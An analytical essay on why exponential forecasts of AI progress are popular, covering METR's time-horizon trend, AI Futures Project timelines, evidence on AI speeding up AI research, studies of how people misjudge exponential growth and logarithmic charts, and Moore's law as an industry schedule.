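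The group's dates have moved in both directions. The December edition of AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both men now assumed that horizons were doubling about every four months, instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, based on his impression of Opus 4.6 rather than on a trend. At a four-month doubling time, this second change brings the date forward by about six months.

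By August the AI Futures Project preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The simple version of this method assumes that the extra speed (uplift minus 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time of the extra speed at five months, and the level for an automated coder at 20. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The full model, in which AI also accelerates research, gives an earlier date. A reader commenting on the project's blog quoted a median of October 2027 from the model's website, with an 80% range from November 2026 to May 2031.

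Uplift has a clearer endpoint than the time horizon, but its starting value is harder to establish. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study of programmers, as something like a lower bound. Starting from that value, the same calculation puts the endpoint almost four years away. His growth rate draws on surveys at Anthropic in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the second is an average from a later survey. The group found it encouraging that time horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates, but conceded that the forecasters might have chosen their parameters, perhaps unconsciously, to confirm what they already believed.

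The latest forecast came on 10 November 2026, five days after METR reported how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, had previously given a 50% chance of one before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

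| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in research taste (judgement about experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Uplift gained for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

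These methods overlap considerably, since most of them use Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it. The February date has a particular weakness because it relies on a filter that keeps only unusual simulations. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as before, but their most aggressive earlier forecast gave less than a 4% chance of that by November. A surprise this large is a reason to doubt the model as well as to bring the date forward. They look for where the model went wrong but reach no firm conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

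### Arthur's second economy

Arthur has written about AI mainly as a change in what the economy can combine. In "The Second Economy", a 2011 article in the McKinsey Quarterly, he describes how computers communicate in the background of ordinary business. When a traveller puts a card into an airport check-in machine, airline and security agency systems exchange messages and produce a boarding pass in seconds. Arthur thought this unseen layer would grow into the biggest change since the Industrial Revolution. "Where Is Technology Taking the Economy?", from 2017, extends the idea to AI. Companies used to get intelligence from human workers and can now get it from software that they call on and combine with other functions.

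The 2011 article also extrapolates from a growth rate, as Kurzweil might have done. Arthur noted that American output per hour had grown by 2.5 to 3% a year since 1995 and attributed 2.4 points of long-term growth to digital technology. An economy growing at 2.4% doubles in about 30 years. He concluded that by 2025 the second economy would be as large as the physical economy had been in 1995.

Growth slowed instead, with output per hour in American business rising by roughly 1.5% a year after 2005, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. By 2025 it was about 80% above its 1995 level. That figure includes every source of growth, whereas Arthur had expected digital technology alone to add 100%. He warned that people could dispute the precise figures, and nobody measures the second economy directly, so the failed forecast does not refute his description of it. But he had fitted a constant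 rate to a period when growth turned out to be unusually fast, and nothing in his theory of combination indicated that it would slow.

### Services and normal technology

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, holds a view closer to Arthur's general theory, though he does not derive it from Arthur. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he questions the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that rewrites itself. People develop AI by gathering data, designing networks, training and testing them, and building products, and Drexler treats each of these tasks as a service that AI could increasingly perform. As AI services expand, they come to include the development of new services, so progress can speed up without any one system improving itself. In the long run, the services could cover every task people want done.

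Drexler gives no date, and his account has been partly right. Companies do use AI for separate parts of AI development while people direct the whole process. But he expected many specialised systems, and developers instead found that one large model, trained on general text, could write software, translate and answer medical questions. They have also sold agents that pursue long tasks, because customers prefer not to supervise every step.

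In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus mostly on what happens after a capability exists. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the economy through the same slow stages as earlier technologies, probably over decades. The change can still be important, as it was when electricity transformed industry.

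The first stage is the invention of methods, such as language models. This can go fast, and benchmarks mostly measure progress at this stage. In the second stage, developers turn methods into products that work in a particular setting, and much of the knowledge they need comes only from use. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, had to gain experience on real roads for years, extending their services as the cars proved safe. The third stage is diffusion, which goes as fast as people and organisations change their habits, their training and sometimes the law.

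One of their examples is Epic's software meant to warn hospitals of sepsis. It did well in the company's own tests, but an outside study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then the warning was of little use. A more capable model could make the same mistake if its developers tested it the same way. Electricity illustrates the later delay. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The gains came about four decades after the first power stations, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

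The argument is convincing for hospitals and factories. It gives less reason to expect delay where a customer can adopt AI by opening a web page, and it implies no particular limit on what AI systems will be able to do.

### A forecast from successive waves

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, do forecast a limit. They counted notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and described the running total as the sum of several S-curves:

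L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Each wave i adds aᵢ systems in the end, is fastest in year mᵢ, and takes longer the larger wᵢ is.

| Wave | Fastest year | Systems added in the end |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1957 | 15 |
| Second | 1993 | 63 |
| Third (deep learning) | 2024 | 1,665 |

This curve peaks in 2024 at about 96 new notable systems a year, then falls to 28 in 2035 and 10 in 2040. Jin and colleagues conclude that the present wave will fade around 2035 to 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough, and that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

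Their structure is Kurzweil's succession of paradigms with the next paradigm left out. They expect one, since in their fit each wave began before the last had ended, so the conclusion holds only if that pattern does not continue. The fit is also weaker evidence than it looks. The data end in 2023, before the supposed peak, so the estimated size of the third wave depends on a slowdown that had barely begun. Three waves fit far better than an exponential, but a formula that economists use for financial bubbles, in which growth builds up to a critical date, fits almost as well. Its average squared error, adjusted for the number of parameters, is 15.5, compared with 14.5 for the three waves.

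A bigger problem is that Jin and colleagues count systems rather than measure what they can do. If a few companies focused on a handful of very capable general models, the count could fall while capability rose faster than ever.

### Whether AI speeds up the making of AI

Both accounts allow for AI that helps build AI. In Arthur's account, it would be a building block that people use to find and combine other building blocks, including those of the next AI system. In Kurzweil's, it is the feedback behind his law. Whether the feedback leads to runaway growth depends on its strength. Suppose a gain of one point in capability speeds up research enough to produce another half a point, which produces a quarter, and so on. The gains add up to two points. If each point leads to 0.9 of another, the total is ten. If each point leads to one or more, the total has no limit, and the acceleration sustains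 itself until some other resource runs out.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, analyses this condition and finds that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists explain that the least certain link is how much a more capable AI system speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. An acceleration could fade for lack of data, computing power or experiments, or because AI became good at research without becoming good at other things. They do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their numerical estimates very loose.

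METR's study of Anthropic is the best outside evidence on the strength of the feedback. It found progress roughly twice as fast as before October 2025. Infobae reports a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

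In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model reported a much larger effect, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people answered quickly and because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster in proportion. If the staff were even half right, something other than their labour, such as the computing power available for experiments, would be limiting progress to twice its old rate. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the study and has little confidence in that conclusion.

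Even the evidence that Anthropic removed from the published report might not settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but says publishing the causes of the speedup would show competitors how to go faster.

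Anthropic's public statements have been cautious. Its *When AI builds itself* says that AI does a growing share of AI development, but that no system can yet design its own successor and that such a system is not inevitable. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though not yet twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

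Executives at the leading companies now give dates. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is aiming for an AI system that can advance deep learning research by March 2028. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, who has moved his expectation for full self-improvement from 2028 to 2027. One of his reasons is a new test of research taste that compares AI systems with 24 human experts on eight tasks from real AI development. The best AI system beat the experts at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. The test covers designing experiments and interpreting results, but not choosing the problem. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see its progress, although Clark has presented the earlier date more as a concern than a boast.

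The sceptical case here goes back to Allen and Greaves's complexity brake. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI will become central to AI development, but predicts that friction will grow with it. The more agents and computing power a company uses on a problem, the more of the work is repeated or wasted, so progress looks closer to linear than exponential. Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips show the same kind of loss, since an 18-fold increase in research effort only kept the growth rate constant. METR's estimate is some evidence that AI has so far more than made up for this loss at one company, over about a year.

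### What the forecasts predict and how they have fared

Forecasters often seem to disagree about one date when they are predicting different events. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish what AI can do from its deployment and from the change in society that follows. They illustrate this with a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They say the later date also requires economic deployment. But respondents were told to consider only whether automating each occupation would be feasible, not whether anyone would do it. The 69-year gap therefore shows how much answers depend on the wording of the question, and cannot be used to estimate how long deployment takes.

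| Forecast | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | AI at human level by 2029, Singularity in 2045 | No computer passes a long Turing test by the end of 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Leading companies still need human researchers in 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Jin and colleagues | Present wave fastest in 2024, fading by 2040 | The yearly number of notable systems keeps rising |
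| Drexler | AI automates its own development service by service | A single system redesigns itself with little outside help |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Economic change over decades | AI takes over high-risk work across the economy within a few years |

The trend forecasters have been the most willing to grade their own predictions. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) reported that their quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, AI would take over research between late 2027 and mid-2029, rather than over the course of 2027 as in the scenario. By August the group put the pace at 70 to 90%. Part of the shortfall arose because they lowered their estimate of how much AI had sped up programming when the scenario began. They had also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and saw no sign of it.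 The scenario was too fast on most measures, but much closer than a forecast of no great change would have been. Lifland and colleagues now think reality is five months ahead of the scenario on one measure, how much AI speeds up AI research.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the subject closely, had predicted a smaller speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Naam's evidence that AI systems handle much shorter tasks in real work could be consistent with METR's higher estimate, because AI could speed up the well-defined parts of research while remaining unreliable on the rest.

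Adoption figures give some support to both accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it so little that it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025, doubling every sixteen or seventeen months. That growth is fast for a business technology, but far slower than the growth in METR's time horizons over the same period.

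Revenue has grown much faster. The AI Futures Project reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning over $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release, and that the company's total revenue had been growing tenfold each year, or doubling every 3.6 months. Both trends can be true if a limited number of customers, many of them programmers, are rapidly increasing their spending. Revenue is a more direct measure of demand than of useful results, and one reader of the group's blog objects that it can also rise through pilot projects and generous financing without any change in capability.

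### How each side answers the other

Trend forecasters reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that diffusion hardly matters inside an AI company. Its researchers can use a new model on the day it finishes training, without waiting for regulatory approval or rebuilding a factory. The speedup at Anthropic came from unreleased systems, so it happened without outside adoption. If AI can automate research there, it could become far more capable before most businesses have learned to use the current version, and it might then help with adoption.

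The other side answers that a laboratory is connected to the rest of the economy. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that AI companies have strong reasons to want their systems permitted, adopted and integrated across the economy, and calls the obstacles to this structural. Chips and power stations also take time to build, however fast the software improves. Narayanan and Kapoor add that some knowledge comes only from acting in the world. Even with a better model, researchers need a trial to learn what a drug does in patients, and the length of the trial depends on how quickly the disease progresses.

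Kokotajlo, Lifland, Narayanan, Kapoor and others looked for common ground in a joint article in the magazine Asterisk in late 2025. They agreed that AI behaves like a normal technology for now, but that AI able to do everything people can do would not if companies built and deployed it soon. They disagree about whether such a system is near. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would be strong evidence for the AI Futures Project's forecast, but its absence would be evidence against the forecast only if development had continued at full speed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on the whole industry to slow down, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have supported him. If the companies do slow down, 2027 could end without a fair test of the forecast.

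## Why exponential forecasts are popular

Public argument about AI is now mostly about growth curves and predicted dates, and much less about which technologies people can combine. It is harder to show that Kurzweil's account is more popular than Arthur's in general. *The Singularity Is Near* was an American bestseller, while *The Nature of Technology* is best known among people who study innovation, but there are no public sales figures to compare. Citation counts would not show this either, because many people cite Kurzweil to disagree with him.

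In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe Kurzweil's work as the most influential attempt to show that technology will inevitably transform humanity. They think that the Singularity movement has gone out of fashion, but that its assumptions survive among technical experts who avoid its vocabulary.

The general public seems less persuaded by such forecasts. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave Americans forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, with dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the sample was 2,440 adults in March 2024 and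 that most did not change their minds about when automation would affect them.

People can expect a lot from AI without having any particular curve in mind. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) surveyed 1,026 Swedes and found that 82.6% expected AI to bring medical breakthroughs. The popularity of exponential forecasts therefore needs explaining mostly among people who build AI, invest in it, write about it or campaign over it.

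### How people misjudge exponential growth

Psychologists have known for half a century that people are bad at extrapolating exponentials. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked what it would be five years later. The index was multiplying by about 2.7 each year, which would take it to about 22,000. Nine in ten people gave less than half that.

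Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, describe such answers with a simple model. When a quantity multiplies by e^b at each step, people extrapolate it as if it multiplied by αe^(βb), where α is about 1 and β is usually below 0.2. With a β of 0.2, someone would extrapolate the pollution index as if it multiplied by 1.22 each year and arrive at about 400. Giving people more data points did not improve their extrapolations.

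In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) found that people made much smaller errors when the series was inverted, so that the numbers fell instead of rising. About a quarter of people extrapolated the falling numbers correctly. The history of computing can be presented either way, as more calculations per dollar or as a lower cost per calculation, and people may judge it differently depending on which they see.

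People also underestimate exponential growth in familiar subjects. In McKenzie and Liersch's *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years, so they badly underestimated what they would have at retirement. In Lammers, Crusius and Gast's *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), participants tried to recall the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

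Some of these answers may be more sensible than they look. Pollution cannot multiply by 2.7 every year for long, but someone who expected it to slow down would count as biased in Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiment. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, largely avoided this problem by stating the growth rate. They told 227 students at Swiss universities, none studying science or mathematics, that a country had 974 cases of a disease and asked how many it would have in 30 days. They gave half of the students the daily growth rate and the other half the doubling time.

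| Growth described as | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who answered too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |

Growth of 26% a day is the same as doubling every three days, but the median answers differed by a factor of 17. Students who saw the percentage answered as if cases grew by 9.5% a day, while those who saw the doubling time answered as if cases grew by about 20% a day.

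### Why people who misjudge exponentials accept exponential forecasts

In these experiments, people have to work out a number themselves, while a reader of Kurzweil is given the number and only has to decide whether to trust it. This difference may explain why exponential forecasts are popular even though people who underestimate exponential growth ought to find them absurdly high.

Forecasters also tend to present growth as a doubling time, the form that people handle best. Moore's law and METR's time horizon are both usually stated this way. Most people would find METR's original trend harder to use if it were given as growth of about 230% a year instead of a doubling every seven months.

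Many readers have also heard that people underestimate exponentials. In Schonger and Sele's experiment, 83% of the students who saw the percentage and 91% of those who saw the doubling time thought that most other participants had answered too low. But Cordes, Foltice and Langer found in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* that participants strongly overestimated the accuracy of their own answers. Readers may therefore enjoy an argument that most people fail to see what is coming, and assume that they are among the few who see it. That would help such forecasts spread, but none of these experiments tested it.

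Kurzweil has made this argument since at least 2001. He contrasts an "intuitive linear" view of progress, in which people expect the present pace to continue, with his own "historical exponential" view. He thinks even experts rely on the linear view when they look far ahead, and so underestimate what technology will do.

The psychological evidence supports Kurzweil's claim about intuition, but his argument can also make his forecast seem immune to doubt, because any reader who finds 2045 implausible can be told that they are thinking linearly. If people tend to doubt exponential forecasts whether the forecasts are right or wrong, their doubt is not evidence either way. Kurzweil can fairly ask readers to give less weight to a feeling of implausibility, but he still needs separate evidence that the growth will continue. Pointing to the bias also doesn't rebut a specific reason to expect a slowdown,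 such as the one Moore had in 1975.

The blog post *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* applies the same argument to AI. It notes that some people took Covid seriously when there were only a few hundred cases outside China, because they were following the growth rate. It says the length of tasks AI can complete doubles twice a year, and that anything growing at that rate increases a millionfold in a decade.

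The arithmetic is right in both cases, but it also shows why the growth has to stop. An epidemic that starts with 300 cases and doubles every three days would infect more people than there are on Earth within 75 days. A millionfold increase from METR's 16 hours would mean tasks that take one person more than 8,000 years. The early warnings about Covid were valuable because the next few doublings mattered a great deal, and the next few doublings are also a better reason to watch AI trends than the forecast for ten years ahead.

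There is less direct evidence about AI than about epidemics. University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* reports on experiments in which Nathan Meikle, a business professor there, found that people tend to underestimate what AI can do. He attributes this to exponential growth bias, but people could also underestimate AI because they last tried it two years ago or distrust the companies that sell it. *Anticipating AI* (Fossett et al., 2026) is a registered experiment on how beliefs about AI progress affect what people choose to learn, but the registry lists no results yet.

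Campaigners about the dangers of AI regard the bias as an obstacle. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) lists it, along with people's reluctance to think about death, among the reasons why warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action. The bias is thus used to explain why the public ignores exponential forecasts, but Kurzweil also uses it to argue that readers should believe them.

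### What readers see on a logarithmic chart

Exponential forecasts usually come with a chart on a logarithmic scale, where the trend is a straight line, and people are good at extending straight lines. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*. Participants extended linear trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones when the data were noisy. A logarithmic scale reduced this error.

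Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. Average growth ranged from 31 to 38% a day. On logarithmic charts, people were close to the right answer for the slowest epidemic but tended to underestimate faster ones. They did worst on linear charts whose axis ran up to 10,000, where the first 20 days looked almost flat. Axis length made no difference on the logarithmic charts.

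A chart that helps people extend a trend can still mislead them about its size. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) showed 95 Lithuanian students a chart of three countries' daily Covid cases on either a linear or a logarithmic scale.

| Question | Correct on linear scale | Correct on logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| How many new cases did Spain have on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
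| In which of two periods did Spain's cases rise more? | 95% | 42% |
| How did the gap between two countries change? | 93% | 54% |
| Which country's path will the Czech Republic follow? | 60% | 96% |

On the logarithmic chart, a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 stands for about 300, but many students read it as 500. Computer science students did no better than language students, although a short lesson helped both groups. When the students had to predict how many cases there would be, they guessed too low from the linear chart and too high from the logarithmic one. People therefore sometimes overestimate exponential growth, whereas Kurzweil's argument depends on their underestimating it.

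Melnik-Leroy and colleagues think the two kinds of task explain why earlier studies disagreed about which scale is better. In one study they cite, even professional ecologists read linear charts more accurately than logarithmic ones.

A reader of METR's chart faces both tasks. The straight line makes it easy to see where the trend leads. But the chart gives the step from one minute to two the same height as the step from eight hours to sixteen, and judging by these results, many readers will not notice how different the two steps are. The experiments measure how well people continue a curve. They don't test whether people can tell a trend that will last from one that is about to level off, which is the judgement that matters most for a forecast. A straight line might well make people too confident that the trend will last, but that remains a guess.

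### Moore's law as a schedule

A forecast can also become popular because people find it useful to act on. The chip industry is the best-documented case. Making a new generation of chips takes lenses, chemicals, measuring instruments and design software from many companies. Each supplier has to start work years in advance, and its product is worth little if the others are late. A forecast that gives them all the same date solves much of this problem, even if nobody is sure the date is right.

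At first Moore's law provided such a date informally. In 1992 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group of American chipmakers, began drawing up a common roadmap. It set out how small the features on a chip should be in each future year and what every part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve. Manufacturers from Europe and Asia joined in the late 1990s. Later editions marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet, which showed researchers where to work.

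Firms tried to beat the schedule. The 1994 edition planned features of 0.18 micrometres for 2001, and the 1997 edition moved them up to 1999. Moore said in the 1990s that his law had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies expected to lose out if they fell behind the curve.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that a technology can keep improving along one path partly because engineers and investors believe it will. They put their money and effort into that path and little into the alternatives, so it does improve faster. In *The Long Arm of Moore's Law* (2017), the historian Cyrus Mody describes how companies and government agencies also organised university research around keeping Moore's Law going.

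This helps explain why chip makers kept paying for the growing research effort that Bloom and colleagues measured. A company might have slowed down if it had considered only its own costs, but expecting its rivals to meet the roadmap gave it a reason to continue.

The schedule cannot explain the whole trend, though. Transistor counts had been doubling for three decades before the first roadmap, and MacKenzie's argument about shared belief covers only part of that time, since nobody believed in Moore's law before 1965. Many of the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts also became steadily cheaper without a famous law to follow. Belief could not make an impossible design work, either. The industry published its last roadmap of this kind in 2016, when shrinking transistors had become so difficult and expensive that only a handful of companies still attempted the smallest sizes. The roadmap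 probably made the trend steadier and kept it going for longer, but nobody can say by how much, because there was no second chip industry without a roadmap to compare it with.

### Forecasts that attract money and allies

Sociologists have studied the same process in technologies that don't yet work. In the 1990s, Harro van Lente described how a promise about a technology can turn into a requirement. Researchers promise a result to win support, a funder or a company puts the result into its plans, and the researchers then have to deliver it. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), by Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente, reviews this work. It argues that expectations attract investment, give people in different organisations a common aim, and make a field seem legitimate before it has produced many results.

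In this view, a forecast has to give people something to do if it is to spread, but it doesn't have to be accurate. People can put off acting on a forecast with no date. From "AI will match a human researcher by 2028", an investor can work out when to buy, a rival company how fast to move, and a government how long it has to pass a law.

Fisher and Severini see this pressure in the belief that human-level AI is coming. If someone is bound to build it, and whoever builds it first gains an enormous advantage, then every company and country has a reason to hurry. Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer and computer scientist, made this competition part of his argument for the Singularity in 1993. In 1983, he had written that the technical route to the Singularity could not yet be predicted but was "not important".

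The historian Henry Adams reached a similar conclusion eighty years before Vinge. In 1904 he turned the doubling rate of coal output into a "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to human thought. As Fisher and Severini recount, he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, which has not happened. No industry planned its work around Adams's law, so the appeal of a single accelerating curve is older than Moore's law and does not depend on anyone profiting from it.

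Borup and his colleagues also discuss who believes a forecast most firmly, drawing on MacKenzie's research on missile guidance. He found that the people who produce technical knowledge are often less sure of it than those who merely use it, because they know how it was made. METR fits this pattern, since it warns readers not to rely on its figures above 16 hours. Forecasts about AI research fit less well, because some of the earliest predicted dates come from people inside AI companies. These people may know something that outsiders don't, but they also have more to gain from being believed.

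### The reception of METR's chart

METR published its chart in March 2025 and added new systems to it until May 2026. Nguyen and Fithian describe how widely it spread in that time. The New York Times called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire" and later compared the chart to Moore's law. Nguyen and Fithian think the chart persuaded many people that AI as a whole was advancing exponentially and, presumably as a result, that investing in it would bring returns. They do not claim to have measured either effect.

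Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, preferred to compare METR's chart to the Keeling curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the air that Charles David Keeling began in Hawaii in 1958. The curve gave scientists and governments one rising line to refer to when they argued about the climate, and Steinhardt thinks the chart could do the same for the risks of AI. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the chart helped start the campaign to slow AI development before the idea reached the front pages in summer 2026. They name the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders among the advocates.

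The two comparisons imply opposite responses. Chip makers treated Moore's law as a target to meet, whereas most people who show the Keeling curve hope the trend will not continue. A chart of AI progress can therefore attract more investment, but it can also strengthen the case for a slowdown and so help make its own forecast wrong.

The comparisons with transistors and carbon dioxide also make METR's chart look more solid than it is. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, those are physical quantities, while a time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on the choice of tasks and on the method. Critics have questioned both.

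People with no stake in the AI industry also use the chart. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, who criticize economic growth as a goal for rich countries, cite the seven-month doubling time in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). They compare it with Moore's law and repeat the physicist Albert Bartlett's complaint that people cannot understand the exponential function. They conclude that AI will be about 5,000 times as capable in 2030 as GPT-4 was, and use this to argue for caps on resource use and for AI that remains a tool under human control.

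O'Neill and colleagues' figure comes from a little over twelve doublings, and they use task length as a measure of capability, which Gregory Lewis and others dispute. They warn that the trend may not apply to real work, but people can easily leave out that warning when they repeat the figure.

### Which explanations researchers have tested

These cases suggest four reasons why exponential forecasts are popular. The forecasts are easy to pass on as a line and a date, they are useful to the people who repeat them, they are partly self-fulfilling, and their short-run predictions have often been right. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

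| Explanation | Existing evidence | What nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to pass on | Experiments on doubling times, charts and dates | Whether forecasts with dates spread further than those without |
| Useful to its users | Historical case studies | Whether people believe a forecast because it helps them |
| Partly self-fulfilling | The record of the chip industry | How fast chips would have improved without a roadmap |
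| Often right in the short run | Thousands of hindcasts of cost trends | Whether a good record is what persuades people |

Menon and Zhang's experiment counts against the simplest version of the first explanation, because giving people a date had little effect on them. Journalists may pick up a forecast because it is easy to repeat, even if that doesn't make their readers believe it.

The second explanation, usefulness, is hard to refute because almost any forecast is useful to somebody. Investors, people who want AI development to slow down, and economists who oppose growth have all used METR's chart. Usefulness better explains why each group adds its own conclusion to the chart than why they all chose the same chart. The chart must also have some other advantage, or at least look more credible than the alternatives.

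A self-fulfilling forecast becomes more accurate as people act on it, and that accuracy may make it more popular. This effect is plausible for AI, since companies that expect the trend to continue buy the chips that help sustain it. But suppliers across the AI industry have not agreed on a roadmap, and there is no estimate of how much of the progress comes from the expectation.

Among people who follow AI closely, exponential forecasts are probably popular mainly because of their good short-run record. These people have watched forecasts of a plateau fail within months, while METR's line, if anything, rose too slowly. They can reasonably trust the trend for the next few doublings, but they have less reason to trust it twenty years out, where errors are much larger, or to extend that trust from hardware to how people will live, where Kurzweil's predictions did badly. Readers who have seen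 a forecaster proved right about chips may trust his other predictions just as much.

Arthur's theory has few of these advantages. It provides no number for a headline, and suppliers couldn't schedule their work around the claim that new technologies will come from combinations of existing ones. To use the theory, a reader has to know a particular technology well enough to see what its parts are and what else they could do, and an analysis of radar doesn't help with penicillin. The theory's successes can't make a forecaster famous either, because nobody is surprised when a new technology turns out to be a combination of older ones.

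An account can still spread without a precise date. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, says only that the changes will probably take decades, yet Nguyen and Fithian name it beside *AI 2027* as one of the prominent statements about the future of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's title sums up their position in four words, and their essay tells businesses and governments what to do in the meantime.
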